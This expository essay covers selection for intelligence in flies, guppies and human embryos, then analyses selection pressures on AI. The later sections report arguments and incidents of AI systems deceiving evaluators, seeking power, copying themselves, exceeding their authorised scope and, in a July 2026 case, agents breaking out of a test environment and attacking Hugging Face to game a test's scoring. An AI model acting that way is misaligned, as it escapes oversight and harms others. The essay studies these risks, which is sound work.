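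Unlike the rats' improvement, the flies' improvement carried over to other tasks. They did better with apple and tomato, which they had never encountered. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, describes another test in which flies had to learn that a particular smell preceded a violent shaking. The selected flies were substantially better at this too, although it involved a different sense, a different punishment and no egg-laying. Selection had apparently improved their ability to learn from unpleasant experiences in general, which is still much narrower than g. A later attempt to breed flies for the smell-and-shaking task itself produced no improvement.

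Flies bred for better learning competed less well as larvae when food was scarce, as Mery and Kawecki (2003) showed in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*. They put larvae in vials with a rival white-eyed strain and too little food for all of them. Larvae from control lines made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, while larvae from the fast-learning lines made up about 55% in theirs. Crosses between the selected lines did no better, so inbreeding was not the cause.

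Fast-learning females also had lifespans 15% shorter than controls, and males 10% shorter. The trade-off works in reverse too. In *Learning ability and longevity*, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found that flies bred for long life learned almost 40% less well when young. Flies bred to survive on very poor food also became worse learners. But when food was plentiful, the fast learners were of normal size, developed at the normal speed and laid as many eggs when young as controls did. Tests under good conditions alone would have missed their most important disadvantage.

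Kawecki suggests that such trade-offs explain why flies have not already evolved better learning, even though they can. The costs may be smaller in other insects. *What are the costs of learning?* compared wasps bred for fast learning with controls and found no difference in lifespan, fat reserves, size or number of eggs. Once the selective breeding stopped, though, the wasps' learning gradually returned to its original level, so natural selection was probably acting weakly against fast learning.

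### Guppies with larger brains

Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues selected for brain size instead of learning, using guppies, a small tropical fish. They could weigh a brain only by dissecting the fish, so they let each pair breed first, then weighed the parents' brains and corrected for body length. *A larger brain confers a benefit* describes three separate stocks of 75 pairs. From each stock, the researchers bred a large-brained line from the offspring of roughly the top fifth of pairs and a small-brained line from the offspring of roughly the bottom fifth.

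After two generations, relative brain size differed by 9% between the lines, so each had moved about 2.25% per generation. If one SD of relative brain size is between 5% and 10% of the average, this is about 0.2 to 0.45 SD per generation. The response then slowed, with the difference reaching 13.6% in the fourth generation and 15.4% in the fifth, when the large-brained fish also had 11.9% more neurons. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* links the response to the activity of a single gene that already varied in the guppies, so differences in that gene may explain much of the response.

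Large-brained females did better than small-brained females at learning which number of symbols went with food. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer young, as Aiello and Wheeler's "expensive tissue" hypothesis predicts. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity* found that the large-brained fish did not compensate by eating more eagerly or digesting their food better, and that large-brained females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks.

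Several biologists questioned how much the experiment showed. Cauchoix and Chaine warned that two generations are too few to separate inherited differences from environmental effects, and recommended checking whether the difference persisted after selection stopped. The continued divergence up to the fifth generation partly addresses this concern. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether a larger brain had caused better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their own interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*.

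Other traits could affect the test. *Artificial selection on relative brain size* (Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues, 2014) found that the large-brained fish had also become bolder, and a bold fish may do better in an unfamiliar tank. Better eyesight doesn't seem to be the explanation, because *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* found no difference in visual acuity between the lines.

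Later tests of cognition gave mixed results. Large-brained males were better at finding their way to a female, but *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports no advantage for large-brained fish among 96 seventh-generation females that had to keep relearning which choice gave food. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* found a survival benefit only in females. A 15% difference in brain size, produced in five generations, therefore improved some abilities in some fish. This fits the weak relationship between brain volume and test scores in people, and it is another reason not to use fossil skulls to estimate how fast g evolved.

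### The expected gain from choosing an embryo

IVF clinics fertilise several eggs, grow the embryos for about five days and transfer one to the womb. They already test a few cells from embryos for single-gene diseases and missing or extra chromosomes. Clinics can use the same DNA to calculate a polygenic score for each embryo, and the parents can choose the embryo with the highest score. Breeders who select animals by their test results have to wait for each generation to grow up.

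The gain depends on how much the scores of one couple's embryos differ. If people chose partners at random, the averages of couples would have half the variance of the whole population, and random inheritance within families would supply the other half. A score that explains a share R² of the variance in IQ has an SD of 15√R² points in the population, and therefore an SD among siblings of

15 × √(R²/2)

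The parents take the highest of n embryos. Let c(n) be the average of the highest of n random draws from a normal distribution with an SD of 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. Compared with picking an embryo at random, the expected gain is

c(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

If the score explains 10% of the variance, its SD among siblings is 3.35 points. With ten embryos, the expected gain is 1.54 × 3.35, or about 5 points.

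Adding more embryos helps little. Going from ten to twenty raises the gain by about a fifth, while doubling R² raises it by two-fifths. Even the best of a thousand embryos would gain only 11 points. Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2019 in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*. They calculated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points, or 2.5 cm of height, with the scores and technology of the time. In most of the large families they studied, the adult child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest.

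An average gain of a few points does not guarantee a gain for any one couple. Suppose a couple has two embryos, the score explains 10% of the variance, and siblings' IQs correlate at 0.45. The embryo with the higher score would become the child with the higher IQ only about 60% of the time.

### How well the scores work within families

The formula assumes that a score predicts differences between siblings as well as it predicts differences between strangers. But only direct genetic effects can make one of a couple's embryos a better choice than another.

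Morris, Davies and colleagues (2020), in *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits*, give an example of how large the other effects can be. They used the DNA of British children to estimate the heritability of their parents' social and economic position, and got 53%. This association arises because parents pass on both their genetic variants and their circumstances, not because children's genes affect their parents' position. A polygenic score for education explained 3% of the variation in both the children's cognitive ability and their parents' position.

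Researchers still dispute how much less well polygenic scores predict cognitive traits within families. *What do polygenic scores really predict*, from King's College London, describes a study of British twins from age seven to 26. The study found that the scores kept most of their predictive power for height and body weight within families, but much less of it for cognitive and educational traits. Differences in families' social and economic position largely explained the loss.

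A company that sells its own polygenic score for cognitive ability published a much more favourable result in 2026. It tested the score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in the UK Biobank whose data it had not used to build the score. Among people in general, the score correlated at 0.41 with the Biobank's short reasoning test and explained 16% of the variance, whereas earlier scores explained about 10% at most. Within families, the corresponding coefficient was 0.36, or 88% as large. Among 736 pairs of American children who had taken ten different tests, the two figures were 0.38 and 0.36.

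The researchers also corrected for the unreliability of the tests. When people take the Biobank's reasoning test twice, their scores correlate at only about 0.61, so part of any score is noise that no gene could predict. Dividing the unrounded within-family correlation, 0.355, by √0.61 gives a correlation of about 0.46 with ability itself. At that correlation, the best of ten embryos would gain 7.4 points. The correction is legitimate if the noise is pure chance, since parents presumably care about a child's ability rather than luck in a two-minute test. But a genetic score trained on one test may also pick up skills specific to that test. This worry is less serious because the corrected correlation was 0.41 in the American children, who took a different and longer set of tests.

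The paper's main weakness is that nobody outside the company can check the score. The researchers withheld the weights and part of the method because of their commercial value, and one of the three reviewers recommended rejecting the paper because of the withheld information. A second score, built from published data, supported the finding that the score keeps most of its predictive power within families, but it did not support the higher accuracy of the company's own score. Independent replication matters more than usual because the company profits from high reported accuracy.

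The score also works less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the Biobank's mostly European volunteers. Its effect was 89% as large among Hispanic Americans, 66% among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans, though the East Asian American sample had only 136 children. These figures describe how accurate the score is within each group, not how average ability differs between groups.

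### Embryos that do not become children

Most couples have fewer than ten usable embryos, and many transfers do not lead to a birth. Suppose a couple has five embryos and each transfer has a 50% chance of success. They transfer the highest-scoring embryo first and work down the ranking until one succeeds. If they have a child, its score is on average 0.66 SD above that of a random embryo, compared with 1.16 SD if the first transfer always succeeded. The table applies these reductions one after another to a score that explains 10% of the variance.

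| Assumption added at each step | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Ten embryos, any of which would lead to a birth | 5.2 |
| Five embryos instead of ten | 3.9 |
| Half of transfers fail | 2.2 |
| The score's effect is 70% as large within families | 1.5 |

With the company's corrected figure for accuracy within families, five embryos and the same failure rate would give about 3 points.

Clinics normally transfer the embryo that looks healthiest under the microscope, so a couple who choose by polygenic score instead may also have to accept one that is less likely to implant. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (2026) compared the two methods using breast cancer scores. The embryos chosen by each method typically differed by only 10–12 points in score ranking, and the study found no support for using such scores on their own in routine care.

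### Selection over several laboratory generations

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated what much better scores could achieve in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would have an SD of 7.5 points, which the formula above gives if heritability is 0.5 and the score captures all of it. Selecting the best of two embryos would then gain 4.2 points, the best of ten 11.5, and the best of a hundred 18.8.

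They also considered repeating the selection without waiting for each generation to grow up. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and choose again. Each round might take six months or less. By their estimate, five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten would add at most 65 points, and ten rounds at most 130, though diminishing returns would make the real gains smaller.

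Biologists have bred mice from eggs and sperm grown in the laboratory, but the technique is not ready for human reproduction. The larger estimates, for multiple rounds of selection, are also less certain than those for a single round. Repeated recombination weakens the links between the variants in a score and the nearby variants that affect the trait. After ten rounds, the embryos would have combinations of variants that no living person has, so no existing data could show whether the score still predicted the trait. The guppies' response to selection slowed within five generations, and the flies became poor competitors within a few dozen. Ten rounds of selection on one score, without checking the results in between, could cause comparable problems in humans, and parents would learn of them only after the children were born.

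### The effect on a population

Embryo selection changes a population's average only in proportion to the share of births that use it. If 2% of births followed selection and each of those children gained 5 points, the average would rise by 0.1 point, or 0.007 SD, per generation. With the 1.5-point gain at the bottom of the table, the average would rise by 0.03 points, or 0.002 SD, per generation, about as fast as the cognitive score rose in ancient West Eurasia.

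To cancel a genetic decline of 0.6 points per generation, like the one estimated from family sizes in the United States, about 12% of births would have to come from embryo selection with a full 5-point gain. If the selected children averaged 105 with a normal spread, nearly 5% of them would score above 130, compared with 2.3% of everyone else. The share of the whole population above 130 would still rise only from 2.28% to 2.33%.

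### What companies sell and what geneticists accept

American companies have sold polygenic tests of embryos for disease risk since 2019, and some now predict intelligence too. The Guardian reported in 2024 that one of them, Heliospect Genomics, was offering to test 100 embryos for up to $50,000 and claimed a possible gain of more than six IQ points. In 2025, Nucleus Genomics began offering a comparison of up to 20 embryos, including predicted IQ, for about $6,000, and Herasight also began selling IQ predictions. Orchid, which sequences embryos' whole genomes, concentrates on disease.

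A claim of six points fits the formula if a couple has ten or more healthy embryos and the score is as accurate as the 2026 study reports. It is too high for a couple with five embryos and average luck. Independent geneticists mostly accept the arithmetic but object to selling the test. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics said in 2024 that polygenic testing of embryos was not yet appropriate for clinical use, and a group writing for the European Society of Human Genetics had already called it "unproven" and "unethical". Clinics in Britain are not allowed to choose embryos this way.

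Researchers are also cautious about selecting embryos to avoid disease, where parents' interests are easier to agree on. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, calculated that rejecting only the embryos with very high risk scores hardly lowers a child's risk. Choosing the embryo with the lowest score can lower the relative risk considerably, but halving a risk of 1% spares only one child in 200. Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021), in *What's the use?*, concluded that selection on traits influenced by many genes has few benefits.

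### Medical and ethical objections

The most direct medical objection is that IVF requires women to take hormones and undergo an operation to collect the eggs, both of which carry risks. Choosing embryos by score adds little to this burden for a couple who need IVF anyway, but a fertile couple would take on all of it for a gain of perhaps two points.

Choosing embryos for cognitive ability could also raise the children's risk of disorders that share some of the same genes. Autism and anorexia are the usual examples. The best of ten embryos has a cognitive score about 1.1 population SDs above the siblings' average. If each SD of the score raised a child's liability to a mental disorder by 0.05 SD, and 1% of people had the disorder, the selected child's risk would rise to about 1.15%.

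The company's 2026 study looked for such harm and found mostly benefits. The American children with higher cognitive scores had fewer psychotic-like experiences, fewer attention problems and slightly fewer autistic traits. Adult siblings with higher scores had lower rates of high blood pressure. These results are somewhat reassuring, but those for the children compare different families, so better homes could explain part of them. The children also joined the study at nine or ten, before disorders such as anorexia usually begin. Some harm might also appear only under hardship, as it did in the fruit flies.

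How much the children would benefit is also unclear. When siblings' scores differed by one SD, their education differed by 0.15 SD and their income by 0.10 SD, but the higher-scoring sibling was no happier and no more satisfied with work. On these figures, the best of ten embryos would get about 0.17 SD more education than a random sibling.

Other objections concern fairness. Rich parents can pay for more embryos and better tests, and a score that is two-thirds as accurate for African Americans would give African American children a smaller gain for the same money. Supporters reply that rich parents already buy private schooling, which has larger effects, and that public funding could widen access. Wider access would not correct the difference in accuracy, because that requires genetic studies of more varied populations.

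The philosopher Julian Savulescu goes further and argues that parents who can choose among possible children have a moral reason to choose the one likely to have the best life. Critics answer that ranking embryos encourages parents to value children for their expected performance, and that a child who cost $50,000 to select may grow up under heavy expectations. If parents choose between two embryos with a 60% chance of picking the abler one, many of those expectations would be mistaken. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (2026) notes that earlier forms of embryo testing drew similar criticism for reducing people to their genes, and that sex selection may reinforce discrimination. It considers two responses, prohibition and cautious use.

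*Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* argues that polygenic scores are useful for populations but much less useful for individuals, and that they can be used for screening but not diagnosis. A regulator who permitted the tests could at least require companies to report the expected gain for the number of embryos a couple has, using accuracy measured between siblings. For most couples, that figure would be well below the advertised one.

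## What AI training and competition select for

General capability is the common factor behind an AI system's scores on many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. Training on varied material favours it because a skill that works on many tasks reduces a system's error more than a skill that works on one. Developers also favour it, since they usually keep designs that score well across benchmarks. Users favour it less consistently because they also care about price and speed.

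### Training, development and use

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind most chatbots, contains millions to trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the main stage of training it predicts the next word of a text, over and over, and gradient descent corrects the parameters after each batch of predictions:

θ ← θ − η∇L

Here θ is the list of parameters, L is the error, ∇L is how steeply the error rises as each parameter rises, and η is the step size. The parameters vary from step to step, and each step inherits the values the last one left. The only reward is a lower error on the training material. If a run of a million steps takes 60 days, each step takes about five seconds.

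Developers vary a model's size, architecture, training data and training tasks, then build on the most successful version, judged by benchmark scores, expected sales and safety test results. Even a model trained from scratch inherits much from earlier ones, because developers reuse architectures, datasets and training environments, as Dan Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. A small experiment can take hours, while a major new model takes months.

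Users choose among the models that companies sell or give away. One person can switch models in seconds, but a company that has built its software around a model may need months. The blog post *Darwin's LLMs* notes that the most popular models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, have millions of downloads and the least popular have none. Running a model more often doesn't change it, so a popular model influences later ones only if its success pays for a successor or other developers copy and modify it.

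| | Biological evolution | Gradient descent | Developers' choices | Users' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of search | Random mutation and recombination, followed by selection | Follows the calculated slope of the error | Deliberate design, with trial and error | Comparison of the models on offer |
| Inheritance of learned content | None through DNA, some through teaching | Complete from one step to the next | Developers can copy parameters, data and the outputs of older models | Only through copies and successors of popular models |
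| Cycle time | 25–29 years in humans | Seconds | Hours to months | Seconds to months |
| Cost of size | Food, difficult births, long childhoods | None within a run, because the number of parameters is fixed | More computing for training | Higher prices and slower answers |

Gradient descent resembles Lande's equation, in which the slope of fitness and the population's genetic variation determine how much each trait changes. But natural selection can follow the slope only through births and deaths among existing variants, whereas a computer calculates it for every parameter at once. In a network with n parameters, a small random change typically alters the error 1/√n as much as a gradient step of the same size. With a billion parameters, that is about 1/32,000, and half of the random changes increase the error. Even the best of a thousand random changes would reduce the error only about 1/10,000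 as much as the gradient step.

### Why varied training builds reusable skills

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) explains why the seemingly narrow skill of predicting the next word can lead to broad ability. Internet text covers almost every subject, and people wrote it by arguing, calculating and recalling facts, so a model that gets better at predicting it also gets better at reproducing the results of those activities. Many other tasks, such as summarising or translating, also become prediction tasks when they are written as a question followed by its answer.

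Suppose the training text contains some of the 810,000 possible sums of two three-digit numbers. A model that memorised these one by one would fail on the rest. A procedure for adding digits and carrying works for all of them, as well as for longer numbers and invoice totals.

Gradient descent tends to find such procedures because it follows the average slope over all the training material:

∇L = Σₖ pₖ∇Lₖ

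Here pₖ is the share of the material that comes from task k. Suppose a hundred tasks supply 1% each. A change that reduces the error by 0.1 on every task reduces the average error by 0.1, while a change that reduces the error by 1 on a single task reduces the average by only 0.01.

This formula does not reward generality for its own sake. Models also memorise facts that appear often, and there is no reward for a skill that the training material never requires. After the prediction stage, developers usually train models further on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Varied tasks may strengthen planning and error-checking in general, but if the tasks are all alike, a trick that works only on them reduces the error just as well.

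### A general factor in AI benchmarks

Several researchers have applied factor analysis to AI models, much as psychologists do with people. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, removed near-duplicates to leave 591, and compared the remaining models' scores on twelve tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialised knowledge. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with about 40% in people.

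Other samples give similar or higher figures. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), found that one component accounted for about 80% of the variance across standard benchmarks. They used this and a few smaller components to predict how models would do on new tasks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component accounted for 90%, but had complete scores on five benchmarks for only 19 models.

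In 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also found a strong general component. He called a second, smaller component "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored high on it. These models were relatively good at tasks that require many actions in a row and relatively weak at mathematics and vision.

The AI figures can't be compared directly with the human 40%, because AI models differ far more than adults do. The largest have thousands of times as many parameters as the smallest. If psychologists tested people aged four to thirty together, age would raise scores on every test and g would account for much more of the variance. Comparing AI models is more like Reader and colleagues' comparison of primate species, which also gave a larger common component than tests of people do.

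Later models also tend to be better at everything. To remove this trend, Krakauer subtracted from each score the value predicted by the model's release date. The five benchmarks still correlated at 0.71 on average, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. Progress over time therefore explains only a small part of the factor in his sample.

Model size may explain more of it. Kearns argues that the general factor in such studies is mostly a stand-in for the number of parameters, which researchers already know without factor analysis. In his statistical model, size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the benchmark scores, with some measurement error. This model fitted the scores from a public leaderboard better than ordinary factor analysis did, and the dominant factor disappeared. Ilić and Gignac also found that larger models had higher general scores,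 but the benefit diminished with size, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

Even if size produces the factor, selection for one ability will still tend to improve others. A developer who enlarges a model to make it better at mathematics will usually make it better at reading too, much as genetic correlations spread the effects of selection in animals. A greater worry, which none of these factor analyses can rule out, is that the scores might rise together without any general ability. Most models learn from the same websites, some of which contain benchmark questions with their answers, and developers tune their models to do well on well-known benchmarks.

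Krakauer thinks the general factor has weakened since developers began training models to reason at length before they answer. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024. The later group contained four models, too few to establish a decline. When he added models to the sample one at a time, the share stayed above 90%.

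He also reports that after he removed the general component from the five scores, the remainders mostly correlated negatively, at −0.24 on average. He takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But his general component weights the five tests almost equally, so the remainders have to add up to about zero. This alone produces an average correlation of about −1/4, whatever the tests measure, so the negative average is not evidence that models trade one ability for another.

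### How fast the scores are rising

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Results from models tested on both old and new benchmarks link the two, so the index can keep rising after the best models reach the ceiling on the old ones.

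According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the highest score on the index has grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024. A later update, with data to September 2026, put the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

METR, a research organisation, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. It records how long skilled people take to do each task, mostly in programming, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released 29 months later, which is almost six doublings. It estimates that the length has doubled every 89 days since 2024, while later estimates by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute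 are closer to four months.

These measurements have become less certain as models have improved. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May it estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR's chart therefore can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed since then.

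Neither measure can be converted into standard deviations per generation. The SD of human ability describes the spread among people, but AI models have no natural population, so their SD depends on which models are counted. A gain of 14 index points is 1.4 SD if the chosen models have an SD of 10 points, but only 0.7 SD if adding smaller and older models raises the SD to 20. The index also tracks the best model, whereas the breeder's equation predicts the average. Nor does "generation" have a fixed meaning for AI, since it could refer to a gradient step, an experiment or a commercial release. METR's measure has a real unit, time, but doubling from one minute to two may not take the same gain in ability as doubling from 8 hours to 16.

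### Price, reliability and safety

Larger models need more computing to run, just as bigger brains need more food. In the simplest design, a model uses every parameter for every word it produces, so ten times as many parameters require about ten times as much computing per word.

Whether extra ability is worth paying for depends largely on whether users can spot the model's failures and how much damage those failures do. Suppose one model costs $1 per task and fails 5% of the time, while a weaker one costs 10 cents and fails 10% of the time. If users can spot a failure and try again, each success costs them an average of $1.05 with the stronger model and 11 cents with the weaker one. If they can't spot failures, and each does $50 of damage, the average cost per task is $3.50 with the stronger model and $5.10 with the weaker one. Competition can therefore favour a weak model for sorting emails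 and a strong one for checking contracts.

Long tasks favour reliability. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step task without error 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 95% of the time. A customer with long but routine tasks may therefore prefer a dependable model to one that can solve harder problems but makes slightly more mistakes.

Some customers don't need one model to do everything. The AI researcher Eric Drexler, whom Maarten Boudry quotes in *What Does AI Want?*, notes that developers increasingly combine many models, each specialised for particular functions. A company might use a small model for routine questions, a larger one for difficult questions and another for images. This weakens the incentive to put every ability into one model, although some part of the system still has to decide which model handles each request.

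Developers also reject models on safety grounds. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Such decisions select against general capability only if more capable models are also harder to control. Otherwise, developers can reject the models that are hard to control and keep the most capable of the rest.

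### Programs that evolve by design

Some AI researchers use evolution deliberately. In the 1970s the computer scientist John Holland developed the genetic algorithm. As *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes, the algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves them by selecting the better ones, mutating them and combining parts of different solutions.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, applies a similar method to computer programs. A user provides a starting program and an automatic test that scores any version of it. AlphaEvolve takes promising versions from a database, and a language model proposes changes to their code. The system runs and scores the new versions, adds good ones to the database and repeats the process. The database also keeps some versions that score lower but work differently, since these may lead to better programs later.

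AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method, based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm, needed 49. Another of AlphaEvolve's programs scheduled work in Google's data centres more efficiently, recovering 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

A language model writes AlphaEvolve's changes to programs, so they are far more likely to be useful than random mutations. But each round of selection rewards only the score on one problem, so the programs are narrow. A program that multiplies tables of numbers can't schedule jobs in a data centre. The general capability is in the language model, and AlphaEvolve doesn't directly select for that capability.

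A fixed test also stops rewarding improvement once a program reaches the highest possible score. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys attempts to avoid this by letting the tasks change along with the AI systems. Some researchers also let the rules of evolution change. Such systems could keep rewarding new abilities, much as competition with increasingly clever rivals may have kept raising the brain size that selection favored in early humans.

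### Hendrycks' argument

Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection applies to AI systems and will favour selfish ones. He argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions. They will differ because customers need them for different purposes. New versions will resemble older ones because developers copy, modify or imitate them. Some will spread faster than others, and he defines a system's fitness as how widely it propagates. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it.

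Hendrycks then argues that competition will push companies and armies to give AI systems more power and fewer restrictions. Suppose one company tells its system never to break the law, and a rival tells its system not to get caught. The rival's system has more options and may earn more, so other companies copy it. He expects that after many such choices, the most common systems will deceive people and seek power. He thinks this could happen even if some developers build altruistic systems, because the selfish ones would outcompete them.

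AI systems meet the three conditions, but so do many harmless products, such as web browsers, which Hendrycks uses as an example of evolution outside biology. Which traits will spread depends on what buyers, developers and regulators reward, which the conditions don't specify. An AI system that breaks the law, for example, may lose customers or lead to fines. His proposed remedies, which include regulation and institutions that encourage cooperation, work by changing these rewards.

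His claim that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime also needs qualification. Fitting a billion generations into 80 years would leave 2.5 seconds for each. But selection requires differences in success, and nobody can tell in 2.5 seconds whether an AI system runs a company well. If a realistic test takes a week, only about 4,000 rounds of selection fit into 80 years.

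*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the more limited claim that selection pressures are one of seven factors that could make groups of AI systems dangerous. Competition may favour undesirable dispositions or capabilities, and models may also pick up bad dispositions from human data. The paper recommends simulating these pressures and testing AI systems with a variety of partners and opponents, since most developers test each system alone.

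### When AI systems design their successors

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models what might happen if AI systems designed their own successors. DNA mutations are mostly small and random, but an AI system could design a successor that has little in common with itself. In the model, a system's fitness is the amount of computing power that humans choose to give its successors.

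In Harris's model, average fitness need not rise, because a successful system may design poor successors. In the long run, the quality of later generations matters more than a system's own success. Suppose design A triples its share of computing relative to a standard competitor in the first generation, and its successors keep that relative share constant. Design B's relative share stays constant in the first generation, then grows by 50% in each later one. After five generations, A's line has three times its original relative share, and B's has about five times.

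Harris proves that fitness will approach the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every system has some minimum chance of starting a line of faithful copies. The second condition prevents good designs from disappearing by accident, and developers can meet it fairly easily by keeping old versions of their models.

A system with high fitness may still be bad for people. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators increases a system's fitness, evolution will select for deception as well as capability. For example, if evaluators score candidates on the sum of real ability and skill at impressing evaluators, and the two vary equally and independently, keeping the top half raises the average of each by 0.56 SD. Harris therefore suggests allocating computing power by objective results on well-defined tasks that don't involve human judgement.

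### Who controls reproduction

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned in April 2026 that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon appear. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which humans choose which systems reproduce, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which systems copy themselves and compete without human control. They call for controls on replication in their abstract, part of which is reproduced in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*.

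They think even breeding could produce AI systems that escape control. Farmers can select cows for milk without making them harder to control, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may help the systems escape. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that AI systems could evolve faster than organisms because they could inherit what earlier systems had learned and improve by design. Nobody has measured how ability and controllability correlate among candidate models, but if the correlation were −0.3, selection that raised ability by 1 SD would lower controllability by 0.3 SD, unless developers also selected for controllability.

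The philosopher Boudry replies that today's AI systems are domesticated. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* argues that this is because humans set the benchmarks and decide which systems to copy. Human Progress's *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* applies the same reasoning to animals. Breeders made dogs less aggressive towards people by not breeding dangerous ones, but house cats are only partly domesticated because many choose their own mates.

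Boudry also argues that a language model has no interest in deceiving anyone, because its future copies don't depend on whether it succeeds. This is reasonable for a single conversation with a customer, but too strong for development as a whole. If developers keep the models that impress evaluators, deceiving the evaluators can affect which models have successors, as in Harris's model.

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts that developers may not understand what they select, but he notes that dog breeders succeeded without knowing genetics. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an undetected flaw in one dog affects far fewer people than a flaw in a model with millions of copies.

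Humans do not fully control AI systems. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring worked. The episode shows that rewarding a test score can encourage attacks on the test. It was not Darwinian evolution, because the agents did not produce varied successors that competed.

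Both sides want to prevent uncontrolled reproduction. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI systems, and he and Simon Friederich agree in *The Selfish Machine* that AI systems competing without human supervision could be gravely dangerous. They disagree with Müller and colleagues mainly about how close such competition is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure how far a system has acquired the ability to evolve, because the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is otherwise hard to enforce.

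Uncontrolled evolution would favour whatever helped AI systems make more copies of themselves, which would not necessarily be general capability. It might favour a small program that spreads easily and uses little computing power. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals without any intelligence.

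## Whether human evolution predicts the growth of AI ability

Humans have gained far more power over their surroundings than chimpanzees have in the six million or so years since their lineages split, although the two species' brains are built much alike. Some AI researchers infer that AI ability could also rise abruptly after a modest change in design or size. The human case shows that such gains are possible, but it is weaker evidence about the speed of AI progress, because much of the human gain came from accumulated culture, which AI systems learn from the start of their training.

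### The argument from chimpanzees

Researchers call the period in which AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it a takeoff, and they disagree about how abrupt it would be. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, revived the economist Robin Hanson's older case for gradual growth. Their best-known opponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose argument from chimpanzees runs roughly as follows:

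1. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains but have much the same design.
2. Humans build nuclear power plants and spacecraft, and chimpanzees build nothing comparable.
3. The two lines separated only six or seven million years ago, a short time by evolutionary standards.
4. A fairly small change to a mind can therefore greatly increase what it can do.
5. AI developers can make changes of that size within months, so AI ability may rise abruptly.

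Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, attributes most of the gain in human intelligence to better algorithms, the procedures by which a brain processes information, and not to brain size alone. He argues that organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if a fourfold enlargement of the brain had been enough, *Australopithecus* would probably have become human much sooner.

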